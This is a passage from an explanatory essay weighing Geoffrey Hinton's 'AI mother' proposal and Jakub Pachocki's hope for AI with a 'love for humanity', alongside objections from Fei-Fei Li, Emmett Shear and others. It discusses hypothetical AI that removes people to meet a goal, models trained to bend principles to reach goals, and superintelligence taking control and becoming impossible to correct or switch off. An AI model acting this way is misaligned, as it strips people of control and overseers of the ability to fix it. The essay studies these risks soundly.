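Hinton admits that he doesn't know how to make an AI care about people. But he thinks that an AI that did care would want to go on caring, because it wouldn't want people to die. This resembles Häggström's argument that an agent will usually keep its final goals. Greater intelligence could also help an AI understand what people meant. In Hinton's example, a moderately intelligent AI told to reduce carbon dioxide might decide to get rid of people, while a really intelligent one would realise that people wanted the reduction so that they could live in a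 better world. Understanding this would protect people only if the AI also cared about what they wanted.

Pachocki likewise wants AI to have a "love for humanity", and describes the two main ways developers try to instil good values. The first, rewarding good behaviour during training, usually works well but can fail in new situations, as the shield-collecting system showed. The second is to build on the examples of good behaviour in the text a model learns from. Further training on very difficult tasks can undermine this, because the model may learn to bend its principles to reach the goal. Neither method yet gives much assurance that a system far more capable than its testers will behave well.

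Other critics reject the comparison. Fei-Fei Li calls it the wrong way to frame the problem, and wants AI that preserves people's dignity and ability to make their own choices. Emmett Shear, a former interim chief executive of OpenAI, would rather build cooperative relationships between people and AI than try to instil human values in AI. An article in TechCentral.ie (2026) calls the maternal metaphor sexist because it assumes that care and self-sacrifice are feminine. Developers could drop the metaphor and still try to make AI care about people, but Li's objection would remain, because people can be well cared for without being able to make their own choices.

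Hinton largely accepts step (3), that more intelligent AI would control humans, and hopes to avoid the harm in step (4) by changing what the AI wants. He prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because you can fire an assistant but "can't fire your mother". In September 2026 he said that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control from people to get things done. Pachocki hopes for AI that loves humanity and still leaves people in control of the future.

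The difference would matter if developers made an AI that cared about people in a slightly wrong way. If people could still correct it or switch it off, they could try to fix the mistake. Otherwise they would have to persuade the AI that it was wrong about what was good for them. Children face the same difficulty with their parents, but most eventually grow up and leave home, while people might always remain dependent on the AI.
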